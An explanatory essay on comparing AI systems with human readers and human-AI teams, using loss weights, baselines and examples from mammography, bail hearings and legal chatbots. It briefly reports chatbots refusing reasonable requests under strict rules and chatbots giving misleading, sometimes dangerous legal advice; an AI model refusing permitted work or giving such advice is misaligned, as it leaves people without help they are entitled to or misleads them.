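# Judging whether an AI system is good enough for a task: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI

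## Three ways to do a task, and how their errors are counted

Hospitals, courts and car makers now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some judgements that people used to make unaided, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether an arrested person should have to post bail, and when a car should brake. People can do such a task alone, an AI system can do it alone, or people can do it with access to the system's output. Whether the system is good enough depends on how the errors compare across these three arrangements and how badly each kind of error harms the people it affects.

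The British National Health Service (NHS) invites women from the age of 50 until they turn 71 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, but *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) cites a 29% shortfall of consultant clinical radiologists in the UK. A screening centre could keep its two readers, replace one with an AI system, or have the system read the mammograms alone. EDITH, a randomised trial of 660,000 women at about 30 centres, tests part of this choice. It compares two human readers with AI as the second reader and with AI used to sort the scans. The trial's public registry entry is ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*.

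Each way of doing the task is a *configuration*: *human-alone*, *AI-alone* or *human-with-AI*. The *incumbent* is the configuration that does the task now and would keep doing it if the clinic rejected the new one. The *baseline* is the configuration an evaluator compares another against, and it may not be the incumbent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography system in the NHS, mainly compared the AI with the first of the two radiologists. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers and the first reader caught 43.7%. The NHS incumbent is both radiologists together, with a further read where they disagree, so a system could perform better than the first reader but worse than the pair.

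Each label covers different workflows. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that researchers tried seventeen ways of fitting AI into one screening workflow, so a result for one kind of human-with-AI may not apply to another. Authors also use the labels differently. In *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis*, Dahlblom, Dustler and colleagues (2022) use "AI alone" for a workflow in which software reads every scan but radiologists still discuss the ones it flags, which is human-with-AI by the definitions above.

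### Right answers and four outcomes

Counting errors requires knowing the right answers, and in medicine these are often known only later. The *reference standard* is the best available evidence of the right answer. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used tissue from a biopsy, or from the whole prostate if a surgeon had removed it. At least three years of follow-up confirmed that a man did not have the disease.

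A badly chosen standard can decide the result in advance. Dahlblom and colleagues point out that if the radiologists' own findings define which women have cancer, the radiologists beat the AI by definition, because a cancer that only the AI detected counts as a false alarm. They therefore added interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, to the standard. The length of follow-up also matters, because the longer it is, the more cancers count as ones a reader might have caught. The NHS percentages above are based on 39 months of follow-up.

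A *confusion matrix* sorts cases into four cells by comparing each decision with the reference standard. A true positive is a diseased scan that the reader flags, and a true negative is a healthy scan that the reader passes. A *false negative*, or miss, is a case that needed action and got none. A *false positive*, or false alarm, is a case that got action it did not need. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applies the same cells outside medicine, to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In that study, a false negative is a release without payment that is followed by a new crime, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have committed one.

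Take an invented clinic with 10,000 scans, of which 100 show disease.

| Configuration | Misses | False alarms | Diseased scans caught | Healthy scans passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-alone | 20 | 500 | 80 | 9,400 |
| AI-alone | 12 | 900 | 88 | 9,000 |
| Human-with-AI | 14 | 600 | 86 | 9,300 |

The *false negative rate* is the number of misses divided by the number of diseased cases. It is 20% for human-alone, 12% for AI-alone and 14% for human-with-AI. The *false positive rate* is the number of false alarms divided by the number of healthy cases (9,900). It is about 5.1%, 9.1% and 6.1%, in the same order. Medical papers usually report the complements of these rates, which are sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that the reader catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly identifies as healthy).

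Accuracy, the share of scans that the reader gets right, is a poor way to compare the three methods when a disease is rare. Only one patient in a hundred here is ill, so a clinic that sent everyone home without looking at any scans would score 99%, higher than human-alone (94.8%), human-with-AI (93.9%) or AI-alone (90.9%). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the rarer the disease, the easier it is to beat a model's accuracy by calling everyone healthy.

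Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it can rise even when misses increase. In *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI*, radiologists read prostate scans from 127 men, 53 of whom had significant cancer. With AI help, their average accuracy rose from 72.4% to 74.8%, but the average number of cancers each reader missed also rose, from 5.2 to 8.2. Total errors fell because each reader raised about six fewer false alarms, as implied by the reported specificities. The change is an improvement only if avoiding those six false alarms outweighs missing three more cancers.

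### What a miss is worth in false alarms

The *loss weight*, written w, puts a number on that trade. Set the harm of one false negative at 1; then w is the harm of one false positive. At w = 0.01, a hundred false alarms are as bad as one miss. The *classification risk*, in the form that Ben-Michael and colleagues use, adds up the two kinds of harm:

classification risk = share of false negatives + w × share of false positives

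Both shares are out of all cases, which makes them different from the error rates above. Human-alone misses 20 scans in 10,000 and raises 500 false alarms, so its risk is 0.002 + 0.05w. Per 10,000 scans, the losses are:

- human-alone: 20 + 500w
- AI-alone: 12 + 900w
- human-with-AI: 14 + 600w

AI-alone and human-with-AI have equal losses when 12 + 900w = 14 + 600w, so w = 1/150. Human-with-AI and human-alone have equal losses when 14 + 600w = 20 + 500w, so w = 0.06. AI-alone therefore has the smallest loss when w is below 1/150, human-with-AI when w is between 1/150 and 0.06, and human-alone when w is above 0.06.

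| Loss weight | One miss is as bad as | Human-alone | AI-alone | Human-with-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 500 false alarms | 21.0 | **13.8** | 15.2 |
| 0.03 | about 33 false alarms | 35.0 | 39.0 | **32.0** |
| 0.1 | 10 false alarms | **70.0** | 102.0 | 74.0 |

Each boundary is the number of false alarms added for each extra diseased patient caught. Moving from human-alone to human-with-AI catches six more patients and adds 100 false alarms, or about 17 per extra patient. Moving from human-with-AI to AI-alone catches two more patients and adds another 300 false alarms, or 150 per extra patient. A clinic that would accept 17 false alarms to catch one more patient, but not 150, should use human-with-AI. The error counts can be used to calculate these ratios, but not to determine how many false alarms a clinic should accept.

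Van Calster and colleagues also advise comparing any model with two crude policies, treating everybody and treating nobody. Recalling all 10,000 patients for further tests would lose 9,900w, which is less than AI-alone loses when w is below 1/750. Recalling no one would lose 100, which is less than human-alone loses when w is above 0.16. So when w is below 1/750 or above 0.16, the clinic does better with one of these policies than with any reader, human or AI.

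One way to set the weight w is to ask doctors how probable a disease must be before they would act. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who perform extensive surgery when that chance is 10% or more accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, which makes w 1/9. In general, a threshold probability t corresponds to a weight of t/(1 − t). Clinicians from several countries put the reasonable range for t between 5% and 40%, so w ranged from 1/19 to 2/3 even among specialists considering the same decision.

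Another method is to infer the weight from what a screening programme already does. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) had 21 Dutch radiologists score mammograms for suspicion during their ordinary work and collected 40,829 usable readings. They estimate that if each radiologist flagged half a percentage point more of the scans, the programme would find 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 screens, and that if each flagged half a point fewer, it would find 0.27 fewer. That is about 35 more false alarms for each extra cancer found, or about 18 fewer for each extra cancer missed. Choosing to keep the current flagging rate therefore implies a w between 1/35 and 1/18.

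Patients give false alarms far lower weights when researchers ask them. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, cite an earlier study in which women would accept 500 false alarms on mammograms to avoid one missed cancer. In their own experiment, 122 patients and health professionals chose between hypothetical bowel scans. The median participant accepted 2,250 more false alarms for each additional cancer found, but only six for each additional polyp, a growth that may later turn cancerous. For cancer, the median was 4,250 among patients and 1,250 among professionals. A quarter of the participants chose the more sensitive scan however many false alarms came with it. It is hard to see a health service using such a weight. The researchers had told participants that the follow-up examination perforates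 the bowel about once in 500 times, so 2,250 needless examinations would cause four or five perforations for each additional cancer found.

At the invented clinic, AI alone comes out best under the women's 500 false alarms, human with AI under Dutch practice, and human alone under the ovarian surgeons' one ninth. These weights should differ because they come from different diseases and remedies, and a second mammogram does less harm than an unnecessary operation. But a clinic that takes its weight from elsewhere also accepts someone else's judgment of how much a false alarm harms a patient.

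The boundaries also depend on how common the disease is among the patients. Suppose it is ten times as common, with 1,000 diseased scans in 10,000, and every error rate stays the same. AI-alone is then best up to a weight of about 0.07, and human-with-AI is best from there up to 0.66. At w = 0.05, the best choice changes from human-with-AI to AI-alone.

Some of the gap between configurations may come only from how readily each one flags a scan. An AI system usually gives each scan a score, and someone sets the threshold above which a scan counts as suspicious. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study, the software at one threshold did about as well as the first reader on every measure of accuracy. At a more sensitive threshold, it had lower specificity and recalled more women. A higher threshold in the invented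 clinic would reduce the 900 false alarms but increase the 12 misses, so the configurations would have to be compared again.

*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives more realistic numbers, from a simulation of 10,000 women over repeated screening rounds. Two radiologists produced 144 misses and 1,761 false alarms, a radiologist with AI produced 131 and 1,225, and AI alone produced 85 and 4,097. A radiologist with AI does better than two radiologists at any weighting, because it makes fewer errors of both kinds. AI alone does better still if a false alarm counts for less than about 1/62 of a miss. The paper also compares the options by cost-effectiveness. A radiologist with AI was most likely to be the best value when a year of healthy life was valued low, and AI alone overtook it above roughly 35,000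 to 40,000 Singapore dollars.

Classification risk excludes the cost of running each configuration, which can change how the configurations rank. In Hill and Roadevin's simulation, keeping both radiologists and adding AI produced the largest health gain. When they valued health at £20,000 per year of healthy life and subtracted costs, that configuration ranked last of four and AI alone ranked first.

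When people disagree on the weight, an evaluator can test a range of values. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested weights from 0.01 to 100 on interim data from 1,891 arrests. They compared a judge alone with the Public Safety Assessment alone, a scoring formula based on age and criminal record. The judge had the lower risk when needless cash bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime. At every lower weight, the data could not show which had the lower risk, because nobody observes what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it.

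### Three questions that sound like one

"Does the AI work?" can mean any of three things, and in the invented clinic each has its own boundary.

| Question | Comparison | Yes in the example when |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI beat people? | AI-alone against human-alone | w is below 0.02 |
| Does AI help people? | Human-with-AI against human-alone | w is below 0.06 |
| Do people improve on AI? | Human-with-AI against AI-alone | w is above 1/150 |

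At w = 0.03, the AI alone does worse than the radiologists alone but still improves their results. At w = 0.002, radiologists with the AI do better than radiologists alone but worse than the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) name two of the possible outcomes. *Augmentation* is when people with AI do better than people alone, and *synergy*, also called complementarity, is when they do better than both people alone and AI alone.

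Many studies provide evidence on only one of the questions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women in Germany, whose radiologists chose whether to use AI. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when they used it. This is good evidence that AI helps radiologists, under almost any weighting of missed cancers against unnecessary recalls, though the results may make AI look better than it is because radiologists chose when to use it. The study doesn't show how well the software would have done alone.

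Twilt and colleagues tested all three configurations on 360 prostate scans, with 61 readers. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen man with significant cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen man without it. This was 0.882 for the readers alone, 0.916 for the readers with AI and 0.947 for the AI alone. The AI improved the readers' performance, but it performed best alone. The measure shows how well each configuration ranks patients but doesn't weigh missed cancers against false alarms, so a hospital would still have to choose a score threshold and count both kinds of error.

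Whether people working with AI do better than AI alone can depend entirely on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists checked children's X-rays for a condition in which one stretch of bowel slides inside the next. The software alone caught 81.7% of the sick children and correctly cleared 81.7% of the healthy ones. With its help, the radiologists caught only 47.6% of the sick children but correctly cleared 93% of the healthy ones. If one child in a hundred has the condition, the radiologists with AI do better as long as a false alarm is at least a thirty-third as bad as a miss. If one child in four has it, they do better only if a false alarm is at least as bad as a miss.

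## Why "safe enough" and "accurate enough" need a comparison

The board of the invented clinic can't judge whether the AI system is safe enough from its miss rate alone. The system, working without radiologists, misses 12 of every 100 diseased scans, which the board might call unsafe. But the radiologists who would read the scans if the board refused the system miss 20. Refusing it would therefore leave more disease undetected, though it would also spare 400 healthy patients a false alarm. That may be a good reason to refuse, but the board would see it only by comparing the system's errors with the radiologists'.

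The argument behind the example has three premises:

1. Every available way of doing the task makes errors.
2. Refusing one way of doing it leaves another in place.
3. Decision makers should judge a choice by the difference it makes.

If all three premises hold, a system's error rate cannot by itself settle whether to adopt it, because the rate describes one option and a choice involves at least two. The first premise matters least, because the board would still have to compare options even if a reader never erred, though the comparison would be easy. The other two premises are easier to attack.

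### Real alternatives and ideal ones

The economist Harold Demsetz made a well-known version of the argument in a dispute about research funding. Kenneth Arrow had argued that private firms invest less in research than would be ideal because it is risky, and that government or some other body outside the market should therefore pay for it. Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, replied that the failings of firms cannot show that a government would do better, and that the government has to be examined too. He called it the "nirvana approach" to condemn a real arrangement because it falls short of an ideal one. In the passages quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), he contrasts this with choosing among real arrangements, but still accepts the ideal as a measuring stick for all of them. A reference standard such as a biopsy is likewise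 a measuring stick for the readers of scans.

Demsetz described three mistakes that the nirvana approach encourages, and Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds all three in proposals for regulating AI. One is to assume that the alternative is better, as when commentators list a machine's weaknesses and conclude that a person should oversee it, without checking whether the person improves the result. Another is to assume that the remedy has no drawbacks. Zhang's example is China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which forbid so many kinds of output that Zhang expects chatbots to refuse reasonable requests. The third is to imagine that people could be different, for instance by requiring chatbots never to make the careless statements that people make every day. Zhang doesn't measure any of these harms, and nearly all the examples count against regulation. Demsetz's point applies equally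 to a company selling AI, because showing that radiologists miss cancers does not show that the company's software misses fewer.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff came to a similar view by studying dangerous technologies. He and his colleagues wrote *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the book *Acceptable Risk* (1981). In a later article, *Acceptable Risk* (1994), Fischhoff explains that people choose courses of action, along with the risks they carry, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. The same driver may overtake a slow car to save time and put off a trip home until well after the bars close because waiting is little trouble. No single level of risk explains both choices, and Fischhoff suggests avoiding the term "acceptable level of risk" altogether.

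The comparison must therefore be with something the decision maker could choose instead. In *Fallacies of risk* (2004), excerpted in Curry (2013), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls it a fallacy to argue that people should accept a chemical because it is less dangerous than lightning. Nobody is choosing between the two, so a regulator should compare a pesticide with other pesticides, or with ways of farming without one. Similarly, a hospital cannot defend a diagnostic system by pointing out that it harms fewer patients than surgery does.

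Laws do not always specify what an AI system must be compared with. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", but no adopted standard, guideline or court decision yet explains what that level is, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows how the level could depend on the way a system is used, with the example of software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. The software would have to outperform dermatologists if a hospital used it to replace their yearly checks, but a lower standard might be enough if it only supplemented visits to a general practitioner (GP).

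### Advice for people who have no adviser

The second premise looks false for a task that nobody does now. Many people who face eviction or deportation have no lawyer. If a regulator keeps chatbots from advising them, they still get no professional help and still have to decide what to do. They search the web, ask a relative, guess or do nothing, and each of these goes wrong some of the time.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured such a baseline. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots. The others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers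 gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without chatbots. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

A hospital that compared the chatbots' 94.9% with the score of people without a chatbot would have expected a large gain, but the people who used chatbots in the experiment got none. The result is limited because the participants were acting out scenarios rather than worrying about their own symptoms, and the chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are far behind current ones. But one of the researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

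The evidence is thinner in law. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 chatbots with requests for help based on 65 court cases in which someone had practised law without a licence. The chatbots gave advice that only lawyers may legally give in 58.4% of their responses. Four attorneys read ten conversations each and found advice that was incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous, often because the chatbot had not asked for essential facts.

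That is a comparison with a competent lawyer, who is an ideal in Demsetz's sense for a tenant who cannot pay for one. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether chatbots leave people better off than no help. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, but here the human could be the lawyer or the tenant, and those standards are very different.

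Bad advice can be worse than none. In the immigration conversations, the attorneys saw missteps that would make migrants more visible to the officials trying to deport them, a danger they would have avoided by doing nothing. A subcommittee of the Colorado Judicial Branch (2026) warns that a filing with invented cases or the wrong rules can leave people worse off than filing nothing. It also worries that polished answers will persuade some people to go without human help they urgently need. For those people, the chatbot should be compared with a legal aid clinic. A chatbot meant for people with no adviser could help that group and still do harm overall by drawing others away from better advice. Finding out how large each group is would take an experiment like Bean and colleagues', but with legal problems instead of medical ones.

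### When the incumbent is itself intolerable

A comparison ranks the options, but even the best one may be bad. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes a system meant to reduce the number of people in jail before trial. Its developers judged it against the rule that court services already used to set priorities, and it succeeded because it led to a smaller and more equitable jail population. The paper defends this kind of test by arguing that, without a baseline, the standard for a "sufficiently good" model can keep shifting and block any system. It adds that many organisations resist stating their baseline because it is often embarrassing.

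A bad baseline is also easy to beat, so a system can improve on it and still be unacceptable. Someone who thinks it wrong to jail people because they cannot pay bail will still object if an algorithm applies the practice more evenly. This is a fair objection to calling the new system good enough, but it doesn't show that the court should have kept the old rule.

If a practice is so bad that it ought to stop, the comparison should include stopping it. In the invented clinic, that option was recalling nobody. Where stopping would be even worse, as in an overstretched emergency department, it makes sense to adopt the better system for the time being. Fischhoff notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls such a risk "tolerable", meaning that people put up with it until a more attractive trade-off comes along.

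A harder problem is that an improvement can prolong a bad practice. A county that was about to abolish cash bail might keep it because a new scoring system made cash bail look fairer. The third premise covers this effect because it results from the choice, but no count of errors would include it.

### Options outside the trial

Most evaluations compare a new system with the incumbent, but the better of the two may still be a poor choice. Suppose a one-page checklist would bring the invented clinic's radiologists down to 13 misses and 450 false alarms, fewer of each than they make either alone or with the AI. The checklist would then be the best option at any loss weight. A trial that compared the radiologists only with and without the AI could correctly find that the AI helps, and the clinic would buy the AI when the checklist would have been better. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*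 (2026), a framework for outside assessors, therefore asks whether developers have tested a system against simple alternatives that use no AI as well as against the status quo.

Waiting for a better version is another option, and its price is whatever the incumbent's errors cost in the meantime.

Anyone can imagine a better alternative, which brings Demsetz's problem back. A checklist that nobody has tried on real scans is an ideal, so it would be unfair to reject a tested system because of it. A reasonable list of alternatives would include the options that the clinic could put in place by about the same date and for about the same money, with some evidence of how each one performs.

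### When cheap decisions multiply

An error rate measures errors per case, so comparing two rates is enough only if the number of cases stays the same. But AI can make decisions so cheap that people ask for many more of them.

Take an invented advice office that handles 1,000 housing cases a year and gives harmful advice in 10% of them, which is 100 people. A chatbot replaces it, gives harmful advice in only 4% of cases, and attracts 5,000 people. The error rate has fallen by more than half, yet the advice now harms 200 people instead of 100. Whether that is worse depends on what would have happened to the 4,000 newcomers. Let u be the share of them who would have come to the same harm, such as losing a home they had a right to keep, if they had received no advice. The change in the number of people harmed is

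1,000 × (0.04 − 0.10) + 4,000 × (0.04 − u) = 100 − 4,000u

This is zero when u is 2.5%. If more than one newcomer in 40 would have lost the home without advice, the chatbot reduces total harm even though it makes twice as many errors. If fewer would have, it adds to the harm. The two error rates are the same in both cases, so we can't use them alone to tell which case applies.

Something like this may be happening in American courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases. People without lawyers had long brought about 11% of them, but their share had risen to 16.8% by the 2025 fiscal year. The extra cases might be valid claims that people could not have brought before, or hopeless ones that cost defendants money and slow the courts for everyone else. *The New Pro Se* (2026), another study of federal complaints,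 concludes that AI may help more people get into court but not necessarily succeed there.

It is also uncertain how much of the rise comes from AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises Shah and Levy for relying on software that detects AI-written text, and cites a test in which paraphrasing cut such software's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. This criticism weakens the evidence linking the rise to AI, but the count of cases without lawyers does not depend on a detector.

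### Rights, ceilings and the duty to reduce risk

A more basic objection to the third premise is that a choice can improve the overall outcome and still wrong somebody. Suppose 20 of the clinic's 100 diseased patients belong to a minority group. The radiologists miss four of those 20 and 16 of the other 80, while the AI alone misses seven of the 20 and five of the 80. Switching to the AI alone reduces total misses from 20 to 12 but raises the minority patients' chance of being missed from 20% to 35%.

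Fischhoff's own standard, meant for cases like this, is that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He rejects cost-benefit analysis that lets large gains for some people cancel uncompensated losses for others. His test still compares options, but separately for each person. Taken literally, it would block almost everything, since the AI's 12 misses probably include someone whose disease the radiologists would have caught. It works better if it applies to the chances each patient faces beforehand. The minority patients would then have a good complaint, and the obvious remedy would be for radiologists to read their scans and the AI to read the rest, for nine misses in total.

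Some rights rule out an option however accurate it is. Even if software could identify guilty people more reliably than juries do, the state would still owe an accused person a trial.

Legal ceilings on risk also apply regardless of the alternatives. Fischhoff describes a rule under which someone living beside a plant for 70 years may face at most a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a particular emission. He objects that the rule treats a worker who chose cheap housing near the gate the same as a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. In a case about vinyl chloride, a US court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not consider cost when setting an acceptable level of risk. The agency then surveyed the risks people already run and found no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases. Its list of relevant factors included the risks and advantages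 of any alternatives.

Ceilings still have practical merits. Fischhoff says they give designers a clear target and let inspectors check compliance without reopening the ethical argument every time. They are also harder to manipulate than a comparison, where the seller can pick a weak baseline. HSE guidance, for example, sets the limit of tolerable risk, in all but exceptional cases, at a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

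Below those limits, British employers must still reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the courts have taken this to mean that an employer must add a precaution unless the expense and effort are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The duty requires comparing a system with a slightly safer version of itself, even after the system has proved safer than what it replaces. If a radiologist could find three of the AI's 12 missed cancers by spending an afternoon on the scans with the lowest confidence scores, the clinic could not justify skipping that check by saying that the AI already misses fewer cancers than the radiologists did.

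These standards narrow the conclusion of the comparative argument without refuting it. Where a ceiling applies, a high error rate can be enough by itself to refuse a system, but a low error rate is not enough to adopt one, because another permitted option may be better. Rights and ceilings set a minimum level of safety, and the options that meet it still have to be compared.

The minimum standard has to apply to the existing system too. If a regulator holds only the new system to a risk limit that the old one also exceeds, rejecting the new system may leave people facing the larger risk. If every option exceeds the limit, including stopping the task, people can only choose the least bad one and work on improving it.

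### What a complete claim must name

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open with a skin cancer app whose makers claim 99.8% accuracy. To decide whether that is good enough, a buyer would need to know the task, since ruling out melanoma in a worried person is different from checking a high-risk patient every year. The task determines the baseline, which might be a dermatologist, a GP or people checking their own skin. The choice of measure also matters. Melanoma is rare in the general population, so accuracy is a poor guide.

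The buyer also needs a loss weight for each kind of error. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a study of OpenAI's health chatbot, notes that advice that is not urgent enough may deprive a patient of life-saving treatment, while advice that is too urgent mainly adds to the use of health services. The population has to be specific because melanoma can look different in different groups of people, and because the best option can change with how common the disease is. The claim also needs a date because developers update the software and doctors get better tools, so a system can fall behind a baseline it once beat.

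A complete claim for the app might be that, in December 2026, among adults who visit a GP about a mole, a GP using its current version has a lower classification risk than a GP alone at any loss weight between 1/200 and 1/20.

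## Which people to compare with, and under what conditions

Whether software beats "a GP alone" depends on which GP it is compared with. One who qualified last year will probably miss more melanomas than one who has run a skin clinic for twenty years, and both will miss more at the end of a long day. By choosing the people and their working conditions, an evaluator can determine much of the result before testing any software.

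### From the average adult to the doctor on shift

"Human performance" can mean at least six things. It can be the performance of the average person, the average practitioner, the best expert, or a panel of practitioners who pool their judgements. It can also be that of an idealised practitioner who is always attentive and follows good practice, like the "careful and competent" driver in British law on self-driving cars. Or it can be that of whoever would do the job if the AI did not, such as a tired locum (a temporary doctor) or a tenant with no lawyer.

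At the invented clinic, the AI alone misses 12 of the 100 diseased scans and raises 900 false alarms. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the AI's loss is 12 + 900/100 = 21. The table compares this loss with six invented baselines.

| Who reads the 10,000 scans | Misses | False alarms | Loss | The AI alone (21.0) is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained adult | 60 | 3,000 | 90.0 | better |
| Locum on a night shift | 28 | 600 | 34.0 | better |
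| Average radiologist | 20 | 500 | 25.0 | better |
| Careful radiologist, no time pressure | 15 | 450 | 19.5 | worse |
| Best radiologist | 8 | 400 | 12.0 | worse |
| Majority vote of three average radiologists | 10.4 | 73 | 11.1 | worse |

The last row assumes that the three radiologists each have the average radiologist's error rates and make mistakes independently. Each misses 20% of diseased scans, so at least two of them miss the same one 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. Real radiologists tend to find the same scans difficult, so a real panel would improve less on the average radiologist. Even so, a seller who advertised the software as better than the average radiologist and a critic who called it worse than a panel could both be right.

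When a clinic is deciding whether to buy software that reads scans, the relevant comparison is with whoever would read them otherwise. If that is a locum, it matters little to patients that the best radiologist in the country would do better than the software. Comparing with an average can mislead too, because a hospital with unusually good readers could get worse readings from software that beats the national average. Studies of self-driving cars face the same problem, and the better ones compare the cars with human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road.

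The careful practitioner is a more useful baseline for a court or a regulator, which may want a standard that does not drop where the local staff are bad. But nobody can test an ideal person, so someone has to estimate the practitioner's error rate. If that estimate is too low, the baseline becomes the kind of ideal Demsetz warned about.

Even "expert" is an imprecise label. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, specialists in the relevant field average about 70% and leading models scored 85–88%. Some specialists may still have scored higher than the models, and the average doesn't show how many.

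### What researchers report about the people they test

Many evaluations of AI models include little information about the people the models were compared with. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on the literature on measurement to write a checklist for making a good human baseline. They then used it to review 115 human baselines from studies of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

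They found the methods too weak and too poorly documented to support many claims of "superhuman" performance. Romero and colleagues list some of the faults: small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different sets of questions for people and models, and results with no measure of uncertainty. Citing the same review, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were.

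Testing only a few people makes a comparison less certain than it looks. Suppose five radiologists catch an average of 80 cancers in 100, with a standard deviation of eight between readers. The 95% confidence interval for the average radiologist then runs from about 70 to 90. A model that catches 88 might be much better than the average radiologist or slightly worse, and reporting only "80% against 88%" leaves out that uncertainty. A comparison can also mislead when people and the AI answer different sets of questions. Researchers often test people on only part of a benchmark because their time is expensive, and if that part is easier than the rest, the people look better than they are.

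Wei and colleagues' checklist covers the design of a human baseline, recruitment, testing, analysis and documentation. The checklist can't fix a small sample, but if a paper reports that its "humans" were six graduate students, readers can give its claim less weight.

In early 2026, benchmark reports still often left out the conditions under which people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a score. One of the 49 stated a time limit for its human participants, and one stated the screen resolution. Both can greatly affect results when the task is to find a small object in a picture. Without these details, nobody can repeat the tests or tell how long people had to answer, though the omissions don't prove that the tests were bad.

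McCaslin and colleagues propose a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers would describe how they recruited people for the human baseline, how they got them to perform at their best, and how the human test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline would have to explain why and offer another point of comparison. The standard only requires disclosure, so a developer could meet it by honestly describing a poor baseline.

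### Educated adults or the whole world

Two proposals from 2026 try to set a permanent human baseline for general abilities such as reasoning and memory. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. These adults would get the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The evaluator would then calculate the percentage of them that the AI outperforms on each of ten mental faculties.

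This produces a separate result for each ability rather than one overall verdict. An AI might outperform 95% of the sample at reasoning but only 30% at social cognition, and Burnell and colleagues would expect such a system to struggle with some real work. They do not require it to beat the best person in the sample, partly because one more participant could raise the top score, which makes that score's uncertainty hard to estimate.

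Romero and colleagues want a scale based on everyone alive. They give each test question a level,

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B is a base that they calibrate for each ability. With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. An AI's level then tells a reader how rare its ability is among people, whichever benchmark the questions came from. On these scales, current models rank higher for knowledge than for other abilities, which a single "human-level" score would conceal.

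It is hard to know how the whole world would do on a test because nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. The researchers therefore start from tests that people have taken, such as the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and ask a language model to estimate the world's results from them, allowing for age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school. To check the method, they used it to predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's, and the best version had low errors. This is encouraging for groups like those tested, but it is much weaker evidence about people no test has reached, and including those people is the reason for wanting a world scale.

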